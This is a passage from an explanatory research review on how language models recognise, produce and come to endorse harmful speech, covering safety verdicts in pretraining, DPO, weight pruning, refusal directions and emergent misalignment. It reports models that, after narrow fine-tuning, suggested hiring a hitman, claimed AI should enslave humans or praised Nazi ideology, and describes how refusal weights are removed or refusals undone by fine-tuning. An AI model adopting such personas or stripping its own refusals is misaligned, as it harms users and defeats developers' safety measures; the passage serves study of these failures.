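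Wang and colleagues come closest to testing exposure to harmful text without a well-behaved author. They trained a model on real Reddit posts but excluded the toxic words from the loss, which improved the model's recognition of toxic text without making its output more toxic. A classifier's judgement determined which words to exclude, but the model never read that judgement as text. The advantage remained after later training on 150,000 examples of instructions and answers. In a further test with 20 million to 320 million toxic tokens, recognition kept improving as the amount grew, and toxic output rose much less than with ordinary training.

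Wang and colleagues also showed that a model can learn about a word without learning to produce it. They fine-tuned models on facts about invented authors but excluded the authors' names from the loss. The model gave a name in 4.1% of its answers, compared with 34.3% after ordinary fine-tuning, and usually wrote "he" or "she" instead. It answered 20.8% of the questions fully correctly, compared with 28.2% after ordinary fine-tuning and 3.5% without fine-tuning. The same method might work for slurs. They did not test whether their models refused harmful requests, so the results are evidence only about recognition and production.

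### Adding a verdict after each passage

Li, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Safe Data*, kept the text the same and changed only the judgement attached to it. They divided web pages into passages of up to about 100 words. After each passage they inserted a short verdict from a small safety classifier, either "Safe", or "Unsafe" with a category such as violence. They put an end-of-document token after each unsafe verdict, so the model also learned to stop there.

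They pretrained a model with 1.7 billion parameters on this text and used verdicts again in post-training. A second model was pretrained on the same web pages without verdicts and was trained on verdicts only in post-training. When judging whether answers were safe, the first model caught 91.2% of the unsafe ones and the second caught 80.4%. The first raised slightly more false alarms, as 94.9% of the answers it flagged were unsafe, compared with 97.8% for the second.

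This is the clearest evidence that framing itself matters, since both models were trained on the same pages. But the first model was also trained on far more verdicts, and the classifier that wrote them had already learned to tell safe from unsafe text. The gap between the two approaches narrowed as model size increased, up to 4 billion parameters. Larger models may need less exposure to the distinction in pretraining to learn it afterwards.

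The position of the judgement may also matter. Maini and colleagues placed their tag at random, so it could come before the harmful words it was meant to mark. A judgement that always follows the passage instead trains the model to assess what it has just read or written.

### Where framing fails

A model can absorb a text's claims even when the text warns that they are false. *Believe It or Not* (2025) trained language models on invented documents that presented false claims as facts. Some began with a notice that they were synthetic and meant to make models believe something false. The notice weakened the models' belief in outrageous claims but made little or no difference for plausible ones. The study did not test stereotypes, but people who hear a stereotype repeatedly often find it plausible, so an article that quotes one to reject it might still strengthen the association in a model.

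Rewriting harmful text as warnings has a similar problem. Li, Tang and colleagues trained models with 135 million parameters on a toy world of invented drugs and their effects. The rules let the models describe a drug's effects, including its side effects, but not name the drug that would cause a given harm. When the researchers removed every statement of the second kind, the model still answered 43.2% of the harmful questions after harmless fine-tuning, because it could work backwards from the side effects it had learned. The rate was 62.0% when they rewrote those statements as warnings instead, and 2.2% when they removed the statements and added verdicts.

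They also tested Maini and colleagues' released model. It refused almost all direct requests before fine-tuning on harmful examples but complied with more than 75% afterwards, and with more than 60% even when it used the tag-based search. The model trained with verdicts complied with only 7% after similar fine-tuning. That result depends on the developer controlling the fine-tuning, mixing a few safety examples into the attacker's data and starting every answer with a verdict. Without those protections, the rate rose to 79.5%. Users of open-weight models can leave them out, so framing does not yet solve the problem that led some developers to prefer filtering.

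Reflection AI did not report using any of these treatments for Beam, which is about 60 times as large as the largest model in the framing experiments. The company taught Beam safety principles after pretraining. It trained a separate copy of the model on them, then combined what that copy had learned with the skills of another copy.

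## Are recognising harm and producing it separate inside the model?

Developers who add labels or use preference training want a model that writes less abuse but still recognises it well. If a model used the same parameters to recognise insults and to write them, training it to be worse at writing them would also make it worse at recognising them. Developers would then have to choose between a model that can write hate speech and one that cannot moderate it.

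The filtering experiments suggest that recognising harm and producing it are somewhat separate, since toxic output fell much more than recognition. But they compared models trained on different data, which reveals little about how either ability works. A more direct test is to change one part of a trained model and see which abilities get worse.

### Preference training leaves the toxic vectors in place

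As a language model processes a token, each layer adds its results to a running list of numbers called the residual stream. Besides its attention heads, a layer has an MLP, which contains thousands of neurons. Each neuron has a key vector k, which determines when it activates, and a value vector v, which it adds to the residual stream x:

MLP(x) = Σ mᵢvᵢ, where mᵢ = σ(kᵢ · x)

The function σ keeps mᵢ close to zero unless x points in a similar direction to the neuron's key. The model uses the final residual stream to choose its next token, so a value vector can make particular words more likely.

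Lee, Bai and colleagues (2024), in *A Mechanistic Understanding of Alignment Algorithms*, looked for value vectors that promote toxic words in GPT-2 medium. They trained a probe that recognised toxic comments from the last layer's activations with 94% accuracy, then picked out the 128 value vectors, of the model's 98,304, that were closest in direction to the probe. One of these promotes words such as "delusional", "hypocritical" and "arrogant", and another promotes "idiots", "stupid" and "smug". When the researchers subtracted the probe's direction from the activations during text generation, the model's average toxicity score on especially provocative prompts fell from 0.453 to 0.245.

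Recognising and producing harmful speech seem to share mechanisms inside the model, because a direction found through recognition also controls production. *Whispering Experts* (2024) describes a method that relies on a similar overlap. It ranks neurons by how well each one detects toxic sentences, then alters the best detectors to make the model's writing less toxic. However, a model also processes each word it has written before it generates the next, so a neuron that responds to insults would be active during both tasks even if it did nothing to cause the writing. The GPT-2 probe also used the last layer, right before the output, where it may have picked up toxic vocabulary more than any judgement about meaning.

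Lee and colleagues next trained GPT-2 with DPO on 24,576 pairs of toxic and harmless continuations, which lowered its toxicity to 0.208. Given the opening "You are such a piece of", the original model continued with a swearword and the trained one with "work". Yet the parameters had hardly changed, and the toxic value vectors had a cosine similarity above 0.99 to their earlier versions. Tiny changes to many other neurons had shifted the residual stream away from the toxic neurons' keys, so those neurons activated less. DPO had bypassed the ability to write toxic text without removing it, and a small edit to the trained model brought its toxicity back up to 0.458.

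Lee also worked on a follow-up, *How Does DPO Reduce Toxicity?* (Yang, Sondej and colleagues, 2024), that corrects part of this account. The team set the activations of a model's 256 most toxic neurons to their levels after DPO and changed nothing else. This produced 24% of DPO's reduction in toxicity in GPT-2 medium and between 2.5% and 16.5% in three larger models.

The rest of the reduction came from small shifts across all the neurons. Slightly more than half of the neurons moved the model away from toxicity and the others moved it towards toxicity, so their effects largely cancelled out. Some of the helpful neurons had value vectors that pointed away from toxicity, and these neurons became more active. When Yang and colleagues copied the shifts of all the helpful neurons, they got more than DPO's full effect in GPT-2 and Mistral 7B, and at least 85% of it in Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 2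 2B.

Preference training therefore changes what a model writes without deleting what it has learned. But both studies measured only the models' output, so they cannot show whether the models could still recognise harm after this training.

### The argument from dissociation

Neuroscientists have long faced a similar problem. If an injury leaves a patient able to understand speech but not produce it, the two abilities may depend on different brain regions, or speaking may just be harder, so that almost any damage would affect it first. Another patient who speaks fluently but understands little would rule out the second explanation. Neuroscientists call such a pair of cases a double dissociation.

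The same caution applies to language models, because writing a page of usable instructions takes more skill than answering "yes" when asked whether a request is harmful. Orgad, Wei and colleagues (2026) carried out the closest equivalent of a lesion study in *Large Language Models Generate Harmful Responses Using a Distinct Mechanism*. They also connect the question to the old philosophical problem of whether knowing how to do something is different from knowing facts about it.

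### Finding the weights behind harmful answers

Orgad and colleagues wanted to find individual parameters, or weights, that help a model carry out harmful requests and that it hardly needs for anything else. They started with 412 harmful requests and the harmful answers that each model gave when its refusals were disabled. For each weight W, they calculated a score from the loss L, which is higher the less likely the model is to give the harmful answer:

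I(W) = W · ∂L/∂W

The gradient ∂L/∂W measures how quickly the loss changes as the weight increases. Setting the weight to zero changes it by −W, which changes the loss by roughly −W · ∂L/∂W, or −I(W). A weight with a negative score therefore supports the harmful answer. For example, a weight of 0.5 with a gradient of −0.02 has a score of −0.01. Removing it would raise the loss by about 0.01 and make the answer about 1% less likely.

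Orgad and colleagues averaged the scores over all the answers and ranked the weights. They did the same with 412 ordinary instructions and answers, but ignored the scores' signs to protect any weight with a large influence on normal behaviour. They then set to zero the weights that ranked high for harmful answers, except those that also ranked high for ordinary ones. The removed weights made up about 0.0005% to 0.001% of the model, or 40,000 to 80,000 weights in a model with 8 billion parameters.

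The main experiments used post-trained versions of Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen2.5 14B and Qwen2.5 32B. A classifier scored each answer from 0 to 1 by how willing and useful it was, so a vague answer scored low even if the model had not refused. In a test that made refusal difficult, Llama's average score fell from 0.55 to 0.04. General abilities declined much less, with the largest drop in instruction following.

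Weights identified using one type of harm also contributed to others. Removing the weights that helped the model comply with malware requests greatly reduced hate speech, instructions for physical harm and sexual content. The researchers had excluded requests that belonged to both the type used for pruning and the type being tested. The sets of weights for different harms overlapped considerably with each other, but hardly at all with those for answering trivia questions.

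Two control experiments make the result more convincing. In the first, removing the same number of random weights of similar size did almost nothing. In the second, the researchers used the same method to look for weights behind factual knowledge. They could not remove that knowledge without also damaging the model's ability to write harmful answers, so the method does not separate every ability it is applied to.

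The effect was smaller in the hardest test, which used new requests and kept the models from refusing. Pruning roughly halved Llama's score there, from 0.67 to 0.35. After pruning, the larger Qwen model still scored 0.46, and the smaller one scored 0.13. When pruned models could not refuse, they often produced repetitive or incoherent text.

### What the pruned models could still recognise

Orgad and colleagues tested recognition by asking models whether a request was harmful and asking them to analyse why. Another model graded the explanations from 1 to 5. Pruned models tended to refuse even these questions, so the researchers used a method that got around refusals for every row below except the one on refusals to explain.

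| Measure | Llama 8B, before | Llama 8B, after | Qwen 14B, before | Qwen 14B, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score for harmful answers | 0.55 | 0.04 | 0.17 | 0.00 |
| Harmful requests identified | 99% | 100% | 99% | 90% |
| Harmless requests called harmful | 2% | 32% | 0% | 8% |
| Quality of explanations | 4.6 | 4.2 | 5.0 | 3.9 |
| Refusals to explain | 50% | 100% | 1% | 99% |

After pruning, the models largely lost the ability to produce harmful content but mostly kept the ability to recognise it. This is the best available evidence that the two abilities are separable, and it comes from changing the model directly rather than from probes. But recognition did get worse, and the pruned Llama called almost a third of harmless requests harmful. In practice, neither pruned model would have been much help to a moderator who wanted an explanation.

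The tests also cover only part of recognising harmful speech. Most of the requests asked for help with something dangerous or illegal, and their wording made the purpose plain. The tests did not include the harder problem of telling a threat from a news report that quotes it.

### Can a model lose recognition and keep production?

A full double dissociation would also need a model that can write harmful text but no longer recognises it, and the evidence for this is mixed. Orgad and colleagues could not remove Llama's ability to detect harm without also ruining its trivia answers and coherence. They succeeded in the smaller Qwen, which stopped identifying any harmful requests, although its explanations still scored 4.5. However, its score for harmful answers fell from 0.17 to 0.07, and its accuracy on general reasoning tests dropped from 66% to 51%.

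Qwen came closer to the missing case after the researchers removed a much larger set of weights that supported refusal. It then readily wrote harmful answers but identified only 18% of harmful requests. Its explanations were fluent but wrong; for example, it wrote that a request to pirate software was harmful because the phrase "pirate software" was ambiguous and might mean games about pirates.

Orgad and colleagues do report a double dissociation between harmful answers and refusal. Removing the weights for harmful answers left refusal intact and even made it more common. Removing a small set of weights for refusal cut the refusal rate from 85% to 6% in Llama and from 100% to 4% in Qwen, and the models wrote more harmful answers. That increase is expected, since a model that stops refusing complies more. The effect of removing the weights for harmful answers is more informative, because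 answers became less harmful even when the pruned model could not refuse.

Refusal is also concentrated in fewer layers than the production of harmful answers. Removing refusal weights in five to seven neighbouring layers had the same effect as removing them throughout the model, but no comparably small group of layers accounted for harmful answers. Orgad and colleagues describe refusal as a gate in front of abilities that remain intact, which fits the finding that DPO leaves toxic vectors in place.

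### Separation grows with post-training

Orgad and colleagues repeated the pruning on base models and on versions of OLMo 3 saved at successive stages of training. The table shows the largest reduction in harmful answers they could achieve without losing more than five percentage points of accuracy on trivia questions.

| Model | When the model could refuse | When it could not |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, base | 47.5% | Not tested |
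| Llama 3.1 8B, instruct | 92.2% | 82.3% |
| Mistral 7B, instruct | 65.5% | 12.2% |
| OLMo 3 7B, base | 37.1% | Not tested |
| OLMo 3 7B, after fine-tuning | 82.4% | 38.5% |
| OLMo 3 7B, after DPO | 98.0% | 83.1% |
| OLMo 3 7B, after reinforcement learning | 99.1% | 72.8% |

In base models, the weights for harmful answers are mixed with those for everything else. Fine-tuning seems to help mostly because it teaches refusal, which pruning then strengthens. A deeper separation appears in OLMo only after DPO. The instruct version of Mistral was trained to follow instructions but not explicitly for safety, and it shows little separation once refusal is excluded. The base versions of Qwen seem to be an exception, with reductions above 93%, but they already refused many requests, so their pretraining data probably included refusals.

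The separation also varies with model size. In the Qwen family, the researchers found none at 1.5 billion parameters, one with drawbacks at 7 billion, and the clearest at 14 and 32 billion. Most of the filtering and 4chan experiments used small base models, so generalising from their results is risky. Filters may lower recognition and production together partly because they act during pretraining, before the separation develops. The OLMo stages differ in more than their safety data, though, so a controlled experiment would have to vary only that data to isolate its effect.

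### Limits of pruning

The removed weights are necessary for much of the harmful output, but not sufficient. If the researchers kept only those weights and set the rest to zero, the model would stop working. Writing a hateful leaflet also takes grammar, knowledge of the target and a sense of what persuades people, all of which the model also uses for harmless tasks.

Fine-tuning on a small number of harmful examples largely restored the behaviour, so pruning had not erased the underlying knowledge. However, some of the new answers had the format of a harmful answer but no useful content. When asked for a poem praising the genocide of the Second World War, a model that had been fine-tuned but not pruned wrote one, while the pruned and fine-tuned model condemned the genocide. The classifier gave the condemnation a higher harmfulness score (0.47) than the praise (0.36). Toxicity classifiers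 similarly fail to distinguish between using hateful words and discussing them.

Pruned models also refuse too much. On harmless questions about personal finance, Llama's refusal rate rose from 2.3% to 70.1%. The smaller Qwen refused only 1.4% of the questions but apologised in 73% of its answers. Developers train models to refuse some financial requests, such as those about insider trading, and the pruned weights seem to affect related topics. Orgad and colleagues present their method as a way to study models and say it is not ready to use as a defence.

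The weights for harmful answers also do not account for every kind of bad behaviour. In emergent misalignment, fine-tuning a model on narrow bad examples, such as harmful medical advice, makes it behave badly in general. Removing the weights for harmful answers before this fine-tuning reduced emergent misalignment only occasionally. Removing a different set, identified from the narrow examples, reduced it much more consistently, and the model could still learn the bad advice. A model that has lost much of its ability to carry out harmful requests could still become misaligned in this way.

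### Separate directions for harmfulness and refusal

Other researchers have looked for the same division in models' activations. *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately* (Zhao, Huang and colleagues, 2025) compares activations at the last token of the user's request with those at the last token of the whole prompt, which ends with a few formatting tokens that mark the start of the model's turn.

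At the end of the request, the activations grouped by harmfulness, so harmful requests that the model went on to accept had activations similar to those of other harmful requests. At the end of the prompt, the activations grouped by whether the model was about to accept or refuse, so the same requests had activations similar to those of harmless requests that it accepted. The researchers calculated a harmfulness direction at the first position, as the difference between the average activations for harmful and harmless requests, and a refusal direction at the second. The cosine similarity between the two directions was only about 0.1 in Llama 2.

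Steering a model along either the harmfulness direction or the refusal direction makes it refuse harmless requests, so the two can't be distinguished by refusals alone. Zhao and colleagues therefore asked models whether a request could cause harm, with "Certainly" for yes and "No" for no. For a request to make a cake, a model normally answered "No". Steering it along the harmfulness direction changed the answer to "Certainly", but steering it along the refusal direction did not. For a request to make a bomb, steering towards refusal changed a correct "Certainly" to "No". The refusal direction seems to promote words of refusal regardless of what they mean in context.

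A reader raised a related objection in a comment on *LLMs encode harmfulness and refusal separately*, the researchers' summary on the forum LessWrong. The reader argued that answering "No" to a question is not the same as declining to answer it, so the direction may not represent refusal at all. The researchers replied that the name describes what the direction usually does, and that it may only have a shallow effect on particular tokens. This weakens the claim that models have a concept of refusal, but not the claim that they represent harm separately.

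The representation of harm is also fairly durable. When Zhao and colleagues fine-tuned models to accept harmful requests, the models' internal signal of harmfulness barely changed. Harmfulness directions differed more between types of risk than refusal directions did. This suggests that recognising harm is more specialised than producing harmful answers, which relied on many of the same weights across types of harm in the pruning experiments.

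The angle between the two directions varies by layer. In *HARC*, Chua, Wu and colleagues (2026) measured the cosine between them at every layer of Llama 3.1 8B. The directions were most similar around layer 12 and nearly at right angles in the late layers. The researchers found the same structure in five model families. *The Geometry of Harmfulness in Multi-Turn Attacks* (2026), a study of long conversations, also describes the two representations as "partially distinct".

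### What post-training adds to recognition

If recognition and refusal are separate, post-training could improve either one. Weng, He and colleagues (2026), in *Attention Sees, MLP Refuses*, compared 18 base models with their post-trained versions, from 1 to 27 billion parameters. They used probes to measure how well each component's output separated harmful from harmless requests. To measure refusal, they converted the residual stream into probabilities for the next word before and after each component acted, and calculated

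R = ln(P(refusal words) / P(compliance words))

A component that raises the odds of a refusal word from 1:1 to 3:1 increases R by ln 3, or about 1.1. The researchers then subtracted the average increase for harmless requests from the average increase for harmful ones, so that a component that raised R equally for both would score zero.

The probes could already detect harmful requests in the base models, and post-training did not consistently improve their accuracy. But it strengthened the MLPs' contribution to refusal in all 18 pairs. The median share of contributions in favour of refusal that came from the last quarter of the layers rose from 23% to 64% after post-training. Attention outputs carried the clearest information about harm, especially in early layers. Post-training therefore seems mainly to connect refusal to an ability to recognise harm that the model acquired in pretraining.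 If a model never learned to recognise harm, post-training would have less to build on, as Longpre and colleagues feared.

The evidence is less clear on whether refusal can be removed without affecting recognition. *Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows* (2026) reports that suppressing refusal in an OLMo model left its moral judgement almost unchanged. Its scores on 48 scenarios changed by only 0.02, and probes could still identify moral content perfectly. Orgad and colleagues, by contrast, found that removing refusal weights made explanations and detection of harm worse. These results may not conflict, because the OLMo experiment changed much less of the model, and choosing between two options is easier than explaining a harm.

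Most of this work on directions separates recognition from refusal, not from production. HARC comes closer, because Chua and colleagues also examined activations while models were writing harmful answers. They found a second harmfulness direction by contrasting the first 32 tokens of harmful and harmless answers. It aligned well with the first direction, which came from the end of the request, even in the late layers where harmfulness and refusal diverge. So the models represented harm similarly when reading a request and when writing the answer, and some registered harm in their own answers after failing to register it in the request. A model with separate weights for producing harm can still recognise harm in what it writes, though recognition alone is not enough to make it stop.

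## Can understanding of harmful speech turn into endorsement?

To predict what a bigot, a bully or a film villain will write next, a model has to learn what such characters are like. A base model uses this knowledge to continue a hostile prompt, but it takes on a different voice for the next prompt. The main worry is that later training could make an assistant speak as one of these characters all the time. It would then express hateful views as its own, even if it had received no hateful text since pretraining.

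In emergent misalignment, fine-tuning a model on a narrow set of bad examples makes it behave badly on unrelated questions, which is close to understanding turning into endorsement.

### From insecure code to praise for Nazi ideology

In *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment*, Betley, Warncke and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 requests for help with programming, each answered with code that had a security flaw and no comment. They then asked the model eight open questions, such as what it would do if it ruled the world. About 20% of its answers were misaligned, compared with none from the original GPT-4o. The figure was about 50% for the newer GPT-4.1.

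When a user said they had had enough of their husband, one fine-tuned model suggested hiring a hitman. Other answers claimed that AI should enslave humans, or praised Nazi ideology. Such praise counts as endorsement because the user had not asked the model to play a villain and the model was not quoting anyone.

The researchers also trained models on secure code, on examples of complying with harmful requests, and on the same insecure code that the user explicitly asked for, for instance to teach a class. None of these models became misaligned in the same way. The original insecure-code models usually still refused openly harmful requests, so they had not simply lost their safety training. Betley and colleagues suggest that the assistant's apparent intent matters more than the content of its answers. Code with a hidden flaw looks malicious unless the user asked for the flaw.

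### Why a hostile character fits the data

*Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI, 2025) proposes an explanation. During pretraining, a model learns many characters, some of them malicious. Fine-tuning on bad answers strengthens the malicious characters because they make those answers more likely, which lowers the loss. These characters also have other habits and opinions, which the model starts to show too.

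A simplified calculation shows how this could work. Suppose the model's answers are a mixture of what different characters c would write:

p(answer | question) = Σ p(c) · p(answer | question, c)

Suppose also that there are only two characters, a careful assistant with a weight of 99.9% and a malicious one with 0.1%. If the careful one writes flawed code 5% of the time and the malicious one 80% of the time, each flawed answer multiplies the odds of the malicious character by 16. Three such answers would raise the odds from 1:999 to about 4:1. Real fine-tuning changes the parameters gradually and takes many more examples, but it also shifts weight toward the malicious character.

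If the user asks for flawed code, however, the careful assistant would write it too. The answer is then equally likely to come from either character, so the odds between them stay the same. This matches the result of the control experiment with the class.

A model could also learn to write flawed code without otherwise changing its behavior. Soligo, Turner and colleagues (2026) found in *Emergent Misalignment is Easy, Narrow Misalignment is Hard* that models can learn this narrow solution, but that general misalignment is more stable and more efficient.

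### The "toxic persona" in GPT-4o

To look for these characters inside GPT-4o, Wang and colleagues used a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks a model's activations a into a sum of directions d from a large dictionary:

a ≈ f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + f₃d₃ + …

The team trained the autoencoder on activations from the base version of GPT-4o as it processed pretraining text. Its dictionary had 2.1 million directions, or features, but only 64 of the weights f could be above zero for any one token. This makes each feature easier to interpret, because a researcher can look up the texts that activate it most.

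They then ran the original and fine-tuned models on 44 prompts and picked the 1,000 features whose activation had grown most. They steered with each of these in turn and found ten that strongly controlled misalignment. The strongest, which they named "toxic persona", was a persona feature, meaning one that represents a kind of character. Adding its direction to the original GPT-4o made the model answer like a comically evil character. Subtracting it from the fine-tuned models suppressed their misalignment. The change in this feature alone distinguished every misaligned model in the main comparison from every aligned one.

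The toxic persona explains only part of the behavior. Strengthening it increased illegal suggestions but not factual errors, and several of the other nine features relate to sarcasm.

Two findings support the idea that the character already exists before fine-tuning. The autoencoder learned the feature from the base model. The team also produced emergent misalignment with reinforcement learning, in which the model only receives scores for its own answers and never sees examples written by others. Some of these models mentioned a "bad boy" persona in their written reasoning.

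In web text, the feature responds most strongly to quotations from morally dubious people. One example is a conversation between wartime airmen joking about their attacks. Another is a news report on an Australian award for the year's worst sexist remarks. The report quotes and condemns a slogan that makes light of rape, so the feature does not seem to distinguish between using hateful words and mentioning them.

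The change was easy to reverse in GPT-4o, where about 120 examples of secure code reduced misaligned answers to 0.1%. The feature may also serve as an early warning. It became more active when only 5% of the fine-tuning examples were bad, but misaligned answers to the usual test questions appeared only once bad examples made up 25% of the data for health advice, or 75% for code.

### Steering four open models

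In *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026) repeated this work on four open-weight models. They fine-tuned each model on 5,400 subtly harmful answers about medicine, law or computer security, then collected 30 answers to each of eight open questions. Another language model judged whether these answers were misaligned and whether they were coherent.

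Fine-tuning strengthened features for sarcasm, manipulation, role-play and "jailbreaks" (attempts to bypass a model's restrictions). It weakened features for refusal, empathy and the model's identity as an assistant. The researchers chose about 30 promising features per model and used them to steer the well-behaved versions. They counted only steering strengths that left at most 10% of answers incoherent.

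| Model | Misaligned answers after fine-tuning | Misaligned answers from steering one feature | Researchers' name for the feature |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 22.9% to 27.1% | 24.6% | Propagandistic praise |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 20.7% to 26.7% | 16.3% | Machiavellian strategist |
| Gemma 2 9B | 16.7% to 27.5% | 35.0% | Prescriptive gender morality |
| Gemma 3 27B | 25.4% to 35.0% | 62.1% | Harmful jailbreak persona |

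Models fine-tuned on good answers in the same fields gave misaligned answers at most 0.4% of the time. In both Gemma models, steering a single feature did more damage than fine-tuning did. Strengthening the jailbreak persona made Gemma 3 call itself a harmful assistant and propose cruel plans, though it sometimes added that the plans were hypothetical.

Steering could also reduce misalignment in fine-tuned models. Weakening a feature for megalomaniacal declarations brought Gemma 2's misaligned answers down to about 1%, whichever field the bad advice had covered. In Llama trained on bad medical advice, strengthening a feature for the assistant role cut the rate from 22.9% to 1.7%. But steering some features that caused misalignment in the original model did little to reduce it in the fine-tuned one, and misalignment was hardest to reduce in models trained on bad security advice. Orgad and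 colleagues showed that pruning can also reduce emergent misalignment.

As a control, Vetter and colleagues steered three of the models with 50 random features each. The average random feature produced misaligned answers only 0.06% to 0.20% of the time, even at its best setting, compared with 2.2% to 4.6% for the average chosen feature. The 62% figure is not comparable to these averages because it comes from the best feature in the most responsive model. Only about a fifth of the chosen features caused any misalignment, but that is still far more than chance would explain.

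### Reading about villains and answering like one

To find out what kind of text these features come from, Vetter and colleagues ran 23 of them over a million web pages. The four models' training data is secret, so they used an open collection that is probably similar. The pages that activated the features most included fan pages about fictional villains, stories of domination and submission, and sarcastic opinion pieces. They also included first-person accounts by victims of abuse, another sign that these features respond to cruelty even when the writer does not endorse it.

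The researchers then tested whether such pages can cause misalignment. They picked the best 1,000 pages for each of three features, had a language model write a matching question for every page, and fine-tuned models to answer each question with its page. Another model cleaned up the pages' formatting but kept their content and tone. For comparison, the researchers had GPT-4o mini write new questions and answers inspired by the same pages.

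| Fine-tuning data | Highest rate of misaligned answers | Incoherent answers in the same model |
|---|---|---|
| Pages written by people | 4.6% | 32.1% |
| Questions and answers by GPT-4o mini | 10.8% | 5.0% |

The human-written pages mostly made the models incoherent. The synthetic answers caused clear misalignment, though much less than the harmful professional advice had. They also caused misalignment in a different model from the one whose feature was used to select the pages.

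The villainous content contributed to the misalignment. Synthetic answers based on the selected pages led to 10.4% misaligned answers in Gemma 3, compared with 4.0% for those based on random web pages. For Gemma 2, the figures were 6.3% and 3.8%. Vetter and colleagues conclude that the content contributes more than the format and artificial style. This is true of Gemma 3, but random pages alone produced more than half of the effect in Gemma 2.

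Wang and colleagues also had trouble causing emergent misalignment with human-written data. They tried wrong solutions to mathematics problems and code with real security flaws, but the toxic persona feature barely activated. GPT-4o gave some misaligned answers, but mostly as it became incoherent, and harmless human-written data had nearly the same effect. When GPT-4o lightly rewrote the human text before training, both misalignment and incoherence decreased, so a language model's phrasing does not cause misalignment by itself.

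These results are evidence against the idea that exposure to harmful text is enough to make an assistant endorse it. Vetter and colleagues suggest that fine-tuning makes the assistant take on a character learned in pretraining, and that synthetic answers are an efficient way to specify which character. A harmful answer to a user's question is something a villainous assistant would write, whereas a fan page only describes a villain.

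However, the experiment does not cleanly separate the effects of reading and answering, because the researchers also trained the models to give the human-written pages as answers. The synthetic text differed from those pages in style, fit with the question and probably point of view, and any of these differences could explain the result. The models had also finished pretraining, so the experiment did not test whether reading less about villains would have protected them. Since Moskvoretskii and colleagues found a usable "evil" direction very early in pretraining, a filter would probably have to remove almost all such text to make a difference.

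### Fine-tuning on swearing

Fine-tuning on offensive language is a more direct test for harmful speech. In *Profanity causes emergent misalignment, but with qualitatively different results than insecure code*, the blogger megasilverfist fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B on about 2,000 factual answers that another model had rewritten with swearwords. Two models screened out answers that were hostile to the reader or demeaned a group, so the data was crude but not hateful.

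The fine-tuned model answered like a person who swears a lot. An automatic judge rated many of its answers as misaligned, but when megasilverfist read the 75 worst-rated answers, only 10 were clearly malicious and 2 more were selfish. The judge was biased against swearing. For example, it gave a vulgar but harmless description of the Svalbard seed vault 10 points out of 100. Still, some answers were nasty in a way the training data was not. When a user offered it a wish, the model demanded that the user track down a woman, whom it described in degrading sexual terms.

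This experiment was small and relied mostly on one person's judgement, but it fits the theory that a model infers a whole character from a narrow habit. It also suggests that the character need not be cartoonishly evil. In a follow-up post, *There are at least 2 emergent misalignment directions*, megasilverfist reports that misaligned models fall into several clusters when compared by their internal directions. Jonathan Bostock (2025), in *Will Any Crap Cause Emergent Misalignment?*, found some misalignment even after training a model on harmless answers that kept mentioning excrement.

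Emergent misalignment might partly be damage to the model rather than a change of character. *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment* (2026) compares how models answer a questionnaire about moral values while playing different people. After harmful fine-tuning, models gave less consistent answers when playing the same person twice. The study proposes that fine-tuning both makes the assistant's character worse and makes the characters a model can play less distinct. To the extent that the characters become less distinct, emergent misalignment would be a loss of understanding rather than a misuse of it.

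### How much of it is abuse or discrimination?

Most studies of emergent misalignment report a single rate, which mixes hate with bad advice and fantasies of world domination. Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, measured eight kinds of misbehaviour separately, including abusive content and discrimination. They fine-tuned eight open-weight models on each of 13 datasets, none of which was designed to teach abuse or discrimination. Their score compares the rate of a behaviour before fine-tuning, r, with the rate afterwards, r′:

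Δ = (r′ − r) / (1 − r)

If a model's share of abusive answers rises from 10% to 55%, Δ is 0.45 / 0.9, or 0.5, because the share has risen halfway from 10% to the worst possible rate, 100%.

| Model | Abusive content | Discrimination |
|---|---|---|
| Ministral 3 14B | 0.64 | 0.70 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.31 | 0.33 |
| Qwen3 32B | 0.19 | 0.17 |
| Qwen3 8B | 0.18 | 0.25 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 0.17 | 0.21 |
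| Gemma 3 4B | 0.16 | 0.22 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 0.05 | 0.01 |
| Qwen3.8 27B | 0.00 | 0.00 |

In six of the eight models, training on unrelated bad examples made abuse and discrimination noticeably more common. The test prompts are designed to draw out bad behaviour, so the scores count both harmful speech that a model produces on request and harmful speech that it endorses. The prompts alone do not explain the rise, because the scores of models fine-tuned on good answers hardly changed. Ministral also lost general ability, which may have inflated its scores.

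Measuring a single rate can miss this entirely. Averaged over the eight models, training on insecure code produced no misaligned answers to the eight questions that Betley and colleagues used, but it raised discrimination by 0.18. *Emergently Misaligned Language Models Show Behavioral Self-Awareness That Shifts With Subsequent Realignment* (2026) reports a similar side effect in GPT-4o, whose output had an average toxicity score of 0.24 on Perspective API after fine-tuning on 800 wrong answers to trivia questions. That is well below the usual cut-off of 0.5, but it is notable because the training data was about trivia.

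Researchers disagree about how a model's size affects its risk of emergent misalignment. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (2026), which draws on more than a million answers, found it consistently only in models with over 200 billion parameters. Vetter and colleagues easily produced it in much smaller models, and Domingues and colleagues found no clear link with size. The type of training data may explain some of the disagreement, since insecure code seems to affect small models much less than bad advice does.

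The two newest models in the table changed least, which is encouraging. However, Domingues and colleagues' fine-tuning method left an important part of 48 of Qwen3.8's 64 layers untouched, and they suspect this is why that model changed so little.

*Overtrained, Not Misaligned* also found that models master the narrow task before they become misaligned, so developers can avoid misalignment by stopping training early. Betley and colleagues saw a similar delay but doubted that stopping early would be enough, because the model they tracked was still improving at its task when misalignment appeared.

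### Stories about AI

If fine-tuning can attach a character to the assistant, pretraining text about AI might do so even earlier. A pretraining experiment by Tice and colleagues supports this. Before post-training, their model chose bad actions slightly more often when it had been trained on extra documents about misbehaving AI, and far less often when the extra documents were about well-behaved AI.

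The researchers had written these documents to match the test scenarios, so they also tried 1,503 questions that they hadn't used to write any documents. On these, the ordinary model and the one trained on the bad examples both made bad choices 40% of the time. Training on the good examples still reduced bad choices, to 6%. Models therefore seem to learn something fairly specific from descriptions of bad behaviour and a more general disposition from descriptions of good behaviour.

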